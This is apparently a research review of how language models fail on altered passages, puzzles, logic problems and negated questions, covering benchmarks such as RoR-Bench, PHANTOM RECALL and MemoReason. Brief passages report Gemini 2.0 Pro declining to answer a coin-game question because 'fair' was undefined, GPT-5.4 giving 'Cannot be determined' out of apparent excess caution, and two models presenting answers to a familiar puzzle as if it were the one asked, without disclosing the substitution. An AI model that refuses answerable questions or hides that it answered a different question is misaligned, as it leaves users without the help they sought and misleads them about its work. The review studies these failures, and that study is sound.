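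Claude's average of 2.0% over 300 reasoning questions would result if every wrong answer to six of them was the real-world answer. With ten invented versions of each question, those six could account for at most 60 of Claude's 325 wrong answers, or just under a fifth. The same calculation gives a lower maximum for each of the other models. Tighidet and colleagues' conclusion that most of the errors were not recalled answers therefore still holds.

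They also considered whether the invented names had hidden the effect, since a model with no training data about Velanthor would have nothing to connect it with France. They kept the real names, changed only the numbers and dates, and retested four models. The rates were still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

Memory could still explain the drop less directly. When a model works out how long after its liberation France adopted its current constitution, it may also partly recall the dates, which would protect it from a mistake in reading or subtraction. It has no dates to recall for Velanthor, so a mistake there produces a wrong answer like 9, rather than the real-world answer. This is only a guess, and Tighidet and colleagues say that their results do not identify the mechanism.

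### Rival explanations

The invented names might be harder to read for reasons unrelated to memory. In the passage about Velanthor, France's Fifth Republic becomes the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council", which the text describes as a semi-presidential system, although a council isn't a system of government. The founder's name, Tarvien Molquesp, is also hard to keep track of. The instructions for generating names required words that English speakers could pronounce, but ruled out ordinary first names, surnames and place-name endings.

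Odd names can't be the main cause of errors for at least two models. On reasoning questions with a new answer, Claude gave 307 wrong answers when only the numbers and dates changed, and 325 when the names changed too. Qwen3.5 35B gave 825 wrong answers with the real names and 745 with the invented ones. OLMo 3 7B Think did make more errors when the names changed too (994, up from 854). The comparison is imperfect because real names next to false numbers may also cause confusion.

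Unfamiliar text doesn't seem to make every question harder. Some reasoning questions have the same answer in the real and invented versions, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions of these, even though they are about the same invented passages as the other questions.

Errors in the templates are a more serious possibility. Suppose the answer key is wrong for the invented versions of 8% of the reasoning questions with a new answer. Every model would then lose about 8% of the answers it had got right. Claude was right on about 97% of the real versions of these questions, so it would lose 7.8 points, which is what it lost. The same assumption predicts the drop to within about two points for seven of the other eight models. The exception is OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which was right on only about 53% of the real versions. It should have lost about 4 points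 but lost 7.8, though the difference is within its margin of error.

So the main results would look much the same if the models read invented passages perfectly and the answer key were faulty. Errors in the key would also explain why extra reasoning didn't close the gap and why so few of the models' wrong answers matched the real-world answer.

Faulty answers seem unlikely to explain the whole drop. At least two people independently reviewed each template, and a later audit found 15 subtly faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at that time, which the team corrected. To explain the whole drop, about 24 more would have to remain among the 300 reasoning questions with a new answer, which would mean the audit missed more faults than it found. A smaller number could still explain part of the drop.

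Two checks in the appendices provide little evidence about the cause. The gap stayed the same when the models chose words with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely one, so that setting doesn't explain it. If familiarity helps, the gap might be larger for passages whose names occur more often in the training data. For OLMo 3 7B Think, whose training data is public, Tighidet and colleagues found no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). This is weak evidence against familiarity as the cause, since all the passages are about famous subjects and the average frequency of the names is a crude measure of what a model remembers.

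Tighidet and colleagues report no human scores on the real and invented versions, and these would be the most useful addition. If people also lost about seven points, the drop would be due largely to the passages or the answer key. It is still reasonable to conclude from the drop that familiarity helps, but the experiment supports this less firmly than the nine significant results suggest.

### Writing sentences from false data

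A study from the same month found almost no effect. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave models short lists of facts and asked them to write each list as one or two sentences. Each list contained true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, false facts made by swapping in other real names and dates, or facts about invented things. Nine models with downloadable weights wrote the sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

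Another model, Kimi K3, rated each sentence's faithfulness to the list from 1 to 5. On average, false facts scored 0.049 lower than true ones, and invented facts scored 0.030 lower. For the largest models, the gap between true and false facts was only 0.02. Adding an instruction to treat the facts as correct even if they seemed wrong made almost no difference.

A few errors clearly came from memory. When the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not been born yet.

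The choice of judge changed the result considerably. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated the same sentences, the penalty for false facts was 0.177, more than three times as large. Kochelka and colleagues trust DeepSeek's ratings less because they matched human ratings less closely. On 108 sentences held out for this check, agreement with human ratings was 0.35 for DeepSeek and 0.71 for Kimi, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had first planned to use DeepSeek, and with that judge alone they would have reported a clear conflict between memory and input.

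Even the small penalty in Kimi's ratings may come from the judge. On the 648 sentences that people also rated, Kimi's ratings were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts but by only 0.16 for false ones. This 0.19-point gap is about four times the penalty. The human-rated sample contains more difficult cases than the full set, so one can't subtract the gap from the penalty, but the true penalty could be zero. *Task Matters* warns more generally that a judge model's own parametric memory can bias its scores.

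MemoReason is less exposed to this bias. It also uses a model as a judge, but only to decide whether an answer means the same as the one in the answer key. In a check of 200 answers, the judge's decisions all matched a person's.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in at least two ways. Writing a sentence from a list mostly means copying the facts, and Sun, Bai and Dredze found that conflicts matter little in tasks like that. The facts were also obscure by design. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models whether each list was true, false or about invented things, the best model was right only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that doesn't know the true date has no memory to conflict with the false one. Their result is good evidence that current open models rarely alter facts they are told to restate, but it doesn't show how well models reason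 about a famous subject when the facts have changed.

### Passages that drift

Wikipedia's editors also change passages, though not as a test. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) examined whether models do worse as a passage differs more from the version they saw in training. They used eight small models whose training data is public, such as OLMo 2 7B, and passages from six question-answering datasets.

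For each passage, they collected other versions from the article's edit history and measured how similar each one was to the text of the same article in the model's training data. To do this they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts and can be compared by a program. They sorted the versions into ten groups by similarity and measured accuracy in each group. They left out any question that the model could answer correctly without the passage, because a right answer would not be evidence of reading comprehension.

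Accuracy generally fell as similarity decreased. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, OLMo 2 7B got 71.1% right in the most similar group and 12.5% in the group with similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Across all models and datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 6.6 points for every 0.1 drop in similarity, though this varied widely. On HotpotQA, the average drop was only about 2.4 points.

These figures are evidence of poor reading only if the correct answer stayed the same, and Wu and colleagues checked this only loosely. For questions whose answer is a phrase in the passage, they required the phrase to still appear. Naomi Daniel's name is still in the football report after someone inserts "almost", so that edit would pass the check even though it changes the answer. The check doesn't work for BoolQ, where the answers are yes or no, and there they only removed passages shorter than 56 characters.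 Some of the remaining versions may have lost the information the question asks for.

Something other than misreading probably contributed to the 12.5%, because guessing between yes and no would give about 50%. The instructions allowed the model to reply "unanswerable", which counted as wrong. The questions that the model could answer from memory were also left out, so on the remaining BoolQ questions its answer without a passage was wrong by definition. If the edited passage doesn't help and the model falls back on that answer, it will be wrong nearly every time. The group of remaining questions may also be very small, since 12.5% is one in eight.

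Wu and colleagues had doctoral students answer questions from each similarity group in four of the datasets, without telling them about the edits. The students' accuracy did not fall consistently as similarity decreased, which is the best evidence that the edited passages were still usable. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain the models' whole decline. But different groups contain different passages and questions, so the least similar ones may be harder for models for reasons unrelated to training data, a problem that MemoReason's pairing removes.

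Large drift is also unusual. In the same researchers' other study of Wikipedia revisions, models did almost as well on the edited SQuAD passages as on the originals. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary revisions reduce performance only slightly, and that the steep declines come from heavily rewritten passages, where the old answer is least certain to still be correct.

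## Puzzles and logic problems with altered conditions

Many books and websites print famous puzzles, usually with the solution, so a model may have memorised a whole line of reasoning rather than a single fact, such as a date in French history. If someone changes one condition, the memorised solution still fits nearly everything except the changed words. This makes an altered puzzle a severe test of reading, because a model that recognises the original can give a fluent, detailed and wrong answer without using those words.

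*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water. The boat takes 8 hours to go downstream from A to B in a current of 3 km/h, and the question is how long the return takes. Going downstream, the boat travels at 18 km/h and covers 144 km. Against the current it travels at 12 km/h, so the return takes 12 hours.

In the altered version, the boat spends the 8 hours "drifting" from A to B. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the water, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km, and the return at 12 km/h takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time that reasons step by step before answering, still calculated a downstream speed of 18 km/h, a distance of 144 km and a return time of 12 hours. It made the same mistake when the word was "floating". It could evidently handle a drifting boat, though, because it took the change into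 account when the problem used both words together.

### RoR-Bench

The boat problem introduces RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language set that Yan and colleagues published in April 2025. It has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs about images. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles, mostly brain teasers and reasoning problems for children, and altered them. Each altered problem had to require a different method, not just different numbers, and have only one reasonable answer, while staying as close as possible to the original wording. One original problem asks when two cars will meet if they drive towards each other from cities 300 km apart. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

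Yan and colleagues gave the text problems to 23 models from 2024 and early 2025, five times each, and had GPT-4o mark the answers. They then repeated the test with a warning at the start that the problem contained no mistakes and that the model should follow the literal wording.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with warning | Altered, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 86.2% | 41.0% |
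| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 86.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 79.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 79.2% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 44.4% | 31.9% |

Scores fell by an average of 52 points from the original to the altered problems. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, as the two rows for Claude show. The warning raised scores on the altered problems by about 5 points on average and by 11 for o1. It also hurt some models, most of all Gemini 2.0 Pro, which became pedantic about the original problems. When asked whether a coin game was fair, Gemini declined to answer because the problem had not defined "fair".

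Showing o1 the original problem and its solution before the altered one raised its score to 38%, slightly less than the warning did. With both, o1 scored 49%, still failing about half of the altered problems.

The size of the drop is somewhat misleading, because Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models could solve. A score of 30% on altered children's puzzles is still low if the answer key is right, but at least one printed item casts doubt on the key. In that puzzle, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim a river share a swimming ring that holds two, and all must cross within 17 minutes. In the usual version everyone needs the ring, so somebody has to keep bringing it back, and the best plan takes exactly 17 minutes. In the altered version the three fastest can swim without it, and all four can cross in 10 minutes. The answer key gives the new plan. A model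 that gives the old plan has probably missed the change, but its answer is still correct because the limit is still 17 minutes.

Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution, including one about which way the smoke blows from an electric locomotive. No model in the main comparison identified more than 14% of these as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 identified 3%. When given the warning and one example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 identified 58%, up from 13%, but DeepSeek-R1 identified only 11%. The unsolvable problems account for little of the overall result, since leaving them out would raise o1's score on the altered problems only from 30% to 34%.

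The main results include no human baseline. People also fall for trick questions, so without that baseline it is hard to say how much of the failure is specific to models.

### PHANTOM RECALL

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, ran a similar test on eleven models, including some newer ones. They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles by hand, changing numbers or conditions so that the answer changed. They describe the models' accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect but give no figure. The table shows the six commercial models' scores on the variants. *PHANTOM RECALL* presents each row as a comparison of answers without and with "thinking".

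| Company | Without thinking | With thinking | Right only without | Right only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29.5% (GPT-4o) | 59.7% (o3) | 3 puzzles | 48 puzzles |
| Google | 48.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 58.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18 puzzles | 33 puzzles |
| Anthropic | 46.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 54.4% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 25 puzzles | 37 puzzles |

Each row also compares two different models, so some of the gain may come from a larger or newer model. RoR-Bench tested the same Claude model with and without reasoning, and reasoning did not improve its performance on altered problems.

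The five open models scored between 22% (Mistral 7B) and 50% (Qwen 2.5 7B). A stricter prompt raised their scores by 5 to 10 points and the commercial models' scores by about 10. The prompt told the model to read the problem twice, use no memorised solutions, assume nothing unstated and check the result against the question. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that people do much better than the models on the variants, but they give no human score.

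The examples include clear misreadings and doubtful puzzles, sometimes in the same item. In a familiar riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that have not eaten for years. He should choose the lions, because they will have starved to death. In the variant, the lions have gone hungry for only three days. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all still chose the lions, explaining that after three days they would be dead or harmless. This is untrue, and a model would be unlikely to say it about lions in another context, so it is good evidence that the models were recalling the original riddle. But the expected answer is the first room, because its raging fires are supposedly in a fireplace. The puzzle describes that room as "full of fireplace of raging fires", and a careful reader might think it unsafe too.

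Another variant has three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the question asks for the probability that any ants collide. There are 2³ = 8 equally likely combinations of directions. The ants avoid each other only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, so the chance of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none can collide and the answer is 0. All three models answered 3/4.

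One of the models wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". It had detected the odd wording and inferred what the writer meant. Nobody can randomly pick a direction that is already fixed, so this is a sensible guess that many people would also make.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Riddles offer a cleaner test because an altered riddle can make perfect sense as written. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the reader only has to count the days.

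The study tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in June 2026 or shortly before. It also tested 100 adults, who answered six items each. The scoring accepted any answer that logically resolved the problem.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, on average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles. In 91% of their errors on these riddles, they gave an inventive explanation where a literal one was enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% across both kinds of riddle, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. No model used its extended reasoning mode, so these scores may understate what they can do. The leading models of late 2026 are also newer than the ones tested.

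Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well the models remembered each riddle by showing them the first 40% of the text and asking for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. General weakness at riddles would lower both scores, so these opposite effects are some of the most direct evidence that memorized solutions cause the errors.

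The comparison with people is less straightforward than it appears in the table, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The human score therefore shows how people read an altered riddle when they have no old answer to recall. People who have known the cowboy riddle for years might well respond to the altered version with the original answer about the horse.

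### Logic problems checked by a solver

Hand-altered puzzles leave room for argument about the right answer. In August 2026, Thatikonda and colleagues published a method that uses a program to work it out:

1. They start with a logic problem and its translation into formal notation.
2. A program changes one logical operator. For example, it replaces "or" with "and", deletes a "not", or reverses the order of two objects.
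3. A solver, which is a program that derives what follows from a set of statements, finds the answer to the edited problem.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites the affected sentence to match the new formula and keeps the rest of its wording.

For example, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes "the blue book is to the left of the yellow book". The solver determines whether this changes which book is in the middle. People who checked a sample of the rewritten sentences largely agreed with them.

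When an edit left the answer the same, average accuracy barely changed, as with the Gemma model in the discussion of consistency. On reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.0% after one such edit, but the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 18% of the edited problems.

Thatikonda and colleagues then made single edits and compared those that changed the answer with those that did not. The problems came from FOLIO, where the model judges whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and Logical Deduction, where it works out the order of a row of objects. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the unedited problems, in percentage points, and how often the model repeated the old answer after an edit made it wrong.

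| Model | FOLIO, same answer | FOLIO, new answer | Old answer repeated | Deduction, same answer | Deduction, new answer | Old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5% | +2.8 | −13.0 | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | 29.0% | +3.4 | −7.7 | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42.0% | −4.1 | −8.7 | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9% | −0.7 | −0.3 | 3.4% |

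Undersensitivity would produce this contrast between the two kinds of edit. Sensitivity to any change of wording can't explain it, because both kinds change an operator and go through the same rewriting. But the problems with new answers may simply be harder. Thatikonda and colleagues suspect this was true for Qwen3 4B, which lost 23 points on FOLIO but seldom repeated the old answer.

Some repetition of old answers is expected by chance. FOLIO has three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model that guessed at random would repeat the old one a third of the time. Gemma 3 27B started from an accuracy of about 80%, so it probably got around 40% of the problems with new answers wrong. It repeated the old answer on 27.5% of these problems, which is about two thirds of its errors. If its errors were spread evenly over the two wrong answers, that share would be half. This is weak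 evidence that the model was biased toward the old answer, because the published percentages imply only 69 edited FOLIO problems. The study tested only small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters.

### Harmless rewording

Neither RoR-Bench nor PHANTOM RECALL pairs its altered puzzles with versions that change the wording but keep the answer. Such versions are as important a control here as they were for "almost" in the football reports, because a model that has trouble with any unfamiliar wording would also do worse on altered puzzles.

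Rewording used to be a considerable problem for language models. Fodor (2025) cites an analysis in *Line Goes Up?* in which slight rewording led ChatGPT to change 20% to 40% of its answers to questions about facts and sentence meaning. With reading passages, the effect was already small by early 2025, when paraphrasing hardly lowered o3-mini's score on CondaQA.

Rewording that changes the logical form is harder. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions. One base question says that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The reformulations of a question include:

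- the contrapositive, which turns the rule around ("If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining")
- a double negation ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?")
- a single negation ("Is the ground not wet?"), which reverses the correct answer
- a change to the passive voice, as a control

The single negation changes the meaning, so the families mix both kinds of edit. The study appeared in July 2026 and used models as they were in April.

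| Model | Base question | All five questions | Contrapositive | Double negation | Single negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
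| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

(The last four columns give the share of families in which the model got both the base question and that reformulation right.)

Much of the fall from 98.9% to 60.3% comes from the size of the families, since 90% accuracy with independent errors would make only 59% of families of five fully correct. Results on the individual reformulations are more informative. GPT-5.4-mini did better on the single negation, which reverses the answer, than on the contrapositive, which leaves it unchanged, so the problem was faulty logic rather than repetition of the original answer. Its reasoning mode mostly fixed this, but telling the model to think step by step raised the share of fully correct families only to 61.7%.

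With reasoning, the larger GPT-5.4's share of fully correct families rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". The model replied "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 "all" and "some" questions, and all of these replies are wrong according to Gu and Chen's answer key. They attribute this to excessive caution. It could also be partly a difference in conventions, because in modern logic "all A are B" does not imply that any A exists, so a question that moves from "all" to "some" may have no definite answer.

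Much smaller changes can also alter a model's answers. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that makes edits such as typing errors and doubled spaces, and previews results on multiple-choice science questions. In one example, extra spaces in a question about which object is opaque changed a model's answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Replacing words with easily confused ones, such as "of" with "off", changed about fifty of each model's answers to the 1,172 questions, or roughly 4%. Average accuracy fell by less than one point because some wrong answers became right. Tran doesn't name the models, and the twelve printed examples are all cases where a right answer became wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

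These are cases of oversensitivity, and they give a rough scale for judging the other results. Simply disturbing the text could shift a score by a few points, but the average drop of 52 points in RoR-Bench is far too large to explain that way.

### Recitation or reasoning

Yan and colleagues conclude that models recite solutions instead of reasoning. Fodor argues more broadly that high scores on published tests are poor evidence of general ability, because models can learn both the answers and the typical form of the questions. The evidence against these views is that models have succeeded on material they cannot have seen, and that they do better when they reason or receive a warning.

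Recitation best explains the answer that the lions would starve in three days, and the finding that remembering a riddle makes its altered version harder. It explains less well why strong models answered questions about MemoReason's invented facts nearly as accurately as questions about real ones. Models also don't always return to a published solution. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from public logic puzzles so that several solutions became correct. Three open models chose the original solution at rates less than one percentage point away from a forecast that gave it no special preference. This counts against recitation only if the models had seen the puzzles in training, which is unknown.

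Newly written problems are stronger evidence against recitation, since models have had no existing solution to memorize. Fodor considers FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems by experts, and objects that its markers check only the final answer, so a model might reach it by superficial rules of thumb. That could happen on any single problem, but using rules of thumb is different from reciting a solution, and the objection becomes harder to defend as the problems become more varied. High scores on older puzzles are weaker evidence for either side. On puzzles without hints in the pilot set of *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol got about 79% right and Claude Opus 5.5 about 69%, but people wrote these puzzles and a community verified the answers, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

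Whether reasoning helps depends on the kind of error. On Gu and Chen's questions, GPT-5.4-mini mostly makes errors in following the logic, and its reasoning mode reduces them. In the boat problem, o1 sets up the wrong calculation at the start, and further steps only continue it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found a similar pattern in altered competition mathematics and puzzles. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did no better on the altered mathematics than Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model it was built on. When reasoning models went wrong, their reasoning increasingly resembled the solution to the original problem as it went on.

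Jang and colleagues also checked whether a model had recognized the altered condition by having another model read the first fifteen paragraphs of its reasoning. QwQ-32B passed this check in about 82% of its attempts at problems adapted from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only 49% of those attempts ended in the right answer. Some of the failures are probably ordinary mistakes on hard problems. In others, the model seems to have recognized the change and then ignored it, so a wrong answer to an altered puzzle doesn't always mean the model misread it.

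A model may ignore an altered condition because it takes the change for a typo. Someone who sends an assistant a famous puzzle with one odd word has quite likely mistyped it, and answering the intended question may be the most helpful response. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation with their warning, which guaranteed that the problems contained no misprints. If the models had merely been correcting misprints, the warning should have restored most of the lost points, but it restored about a tenth of them on average and a fifth for o1. The strict prompt in PHANTOM RECALL also left most of the errors in place.

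The objection also fails where the alteration can't be a mistake. Jang and colleagues adapted a classic problem about breeding rabbits by making the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the pair as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growing population. Another of their puzzles includes an explicit statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs). A model treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi instead.

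The objection is much more convincing for the ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction". In that case, it matters whether the model says that it has reinterpreted the puzzle. One model did, which gave the reader a chance to correct it. The other two presented 3/4 as the answer to the puzzle as written, with no sign that they had answered a different question. The usual scoring marks all three as equally wrong. A fairer test would record separately whether a model solves the puzzle as written, solves the familiar one and says so, or solves the familiar one without saying so.

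## Negated questions and what happens inside the model

Researchers can also make a meaning-changing edit to the question and leave the passage unchanged. Adding "not", for example, usually makes the previously correct answer wrong. Negated questions are convenient for studying how a model works internally because the two versions of the question differ by a single expression, and researchers can trace what that expression changes.

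### Deleting and replacing words

The early work removed words instead of adding them. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word in a question that mattered least to a model's confidence, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his experiments in Colorado Springs. The deletions reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the word "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

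On average, the shortest SQuAD question that preserved the answer had 2.3 words. Crowd workers had an F1 of 81% on the original questions and 32% on the shortened ones.

It isn't obvious what a model should do when the whole question is "did". This model could not decline to answer and had to choose a phrase from the passage. A more telling example is the question of where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage gives the training grounds of two teams, and the first word removed from the question was "Broncos". Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence in its answer hardly changed.

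Feng and colleagues then trained the model to be uncertain about shortened questions. Afterwards, the shortest version of each question that preserved the answer averaged 5.0 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. The Tesla question could now be shortened only to "spend Astor money on?"

Models of 2026 also tend to answer questions that lack a necessary word. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on 142 factual questions without passages, both in full and with the main name or description removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 34% of cases when the question was incomplete. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, up from 39% with the full questions. Only 6% of the answers mentioned the missing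 information or stated an assumption about it. The models ran with little or no reasoning, under an instruction to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged them from asking.

How well a model does without the deleted words also depends on the dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*) removed every noun from two sets of inference problems. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on the older set, but only 14% to 29% on the other, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%), though it was tested on only 400 problems from each.

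Replacing words avoids nonsensical questions. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, used a passage in which Spanish forces capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. BERT-large answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, the probability rose to 99%. The model had trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, so it could have declined to answer.

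They searched for such questions automatically. If x is the original question with its passage, x′ the altered version and ŷ the model's original answer, the search succeeds when

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Swapping names for others of the same type succeeded for 55% of the questions. Swapping ordinary words for others of the same part of speech succeeded for up to 95%. But in samples of 100 successful swaps of each kind, only 51 of the word swaps produced a sensible question whose correct answer had changed, compared with 84 of the name swaps.

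The 55% is the share of questions for which the search found at least one alteration that worked, and it could try thousands per question. A randomly chosen alteration would work less often.

Training on altered questions labelled as unanswerable lowered the 55% figure to 19%. Overall F1 stayed at 76.5%, but F1 on answerable questions fell from 77% to 72% while accuracy on unanswerable ones rose from 76% to 81%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from declining to answer more often rather than reading more closely.

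### Adding "not"

Yoon and colleagues published the most detailed recent study of question edits in October 2026. A program added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing datasets. GPT-5.6 Luna then rejected 17% of the edited questions, mostly because "never" had added an unwanted reference to time. This left 105,048 pairs of questions.

Two of the datasets test facts without a passage. PopQA has short questions such as "What is the capital of India?", and RippleEdits has sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is". Two others come with supporting text about invented subjects. *PhantomWiki* (2025) generates a fictional universe of characters and asks about their relationships, while *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds parallel sets of documents to separate reasoning from stored knowledge. The remaining two have questions about images.

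Each model answered the original and the negated question separately. The table shows how often its answer changed, counting only cases where the original answer was correct.

| Model | PopQA (no passage) | RippleEdits (no passage) | *PhantomWiki* (passages) | *SynthWorlds* (passages) | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 34.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3% | 43.6% | 39.1% | 31.6% | 48.0% |
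| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 44.8% | 70.1% | 42.9% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1% | 31.1% | 50.4% | 42.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8% | 14.1% | 66.4% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.4% | 52.5% | 63.3% | 24.5% | 52.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 56.2% | 32.0% | 65.3% | 30.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 13.5% | 26.8% | 32.2% | 28.9% |

(The last column includes the image datasets, except for OLMo and Llama, which accept only text.)

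GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. When either model changed its answer, the new answer was of the right kind, such as another city, about 95% of the time.

Including a passage had no consistent effect on how often models changed their answers. Averaged over the two datasets of each kind, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 49% of cases without a passage and 35% with one, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 59% and 51%. Gemma 3 4B changed its answer more often with a passage (51%) than without (27%), and most of the other open models showed little difference. Results also varied widely between the two passage datasets. *SynthWorlds* contributes only about 140 distinct questions, even before excluding those a model got wrong, so its figures are rough.

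The passage results show that this kind of error can occur without a conflict with parametric memory, since a model can't have memorised who an invented character's father-in-law is.

Yoon and colleagues show that, on average across the six open models, repetition was more common when a model was more confident in its original answer, though the pattern varies between models. Welbl and colleagues found the opposite association. Their model gave its original answer an average probability of 73% on questions where the search succeeded and 84% where it failed. The two results are compatible because the search required the probability to rise, and a probability near 100% has little room to rise.

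Even without extra training, models were biased towards certain answers to negated questions. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, answers changed less often when the original answer matched the model's bias. The method may exaggerate this effect because the researchers identified each bias from the same test answers, so an answer that a model often repeats is more likely to count as one it is biased towards.

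### From "not" to another city

Yoon and colleagues examined what "not" does inside four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using questions where negation had worked.

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers, which it updates over dozens of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between words, and neurons then process the information at each word separately. The model predicts the start of its answer from the numbers at the last position in the prompt. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the researchers describe roughly this sequence:

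1. In the early layers, information about "not" moves to the words that name the category of answer, "the capital of".
2. In the middle layers, it moves from there, and from other words in the question, to the last position.
3. At the last position, heads that would normally use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" give that word less weight.
4. Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
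5. Certain neurons favour a particular city, such as Paris.

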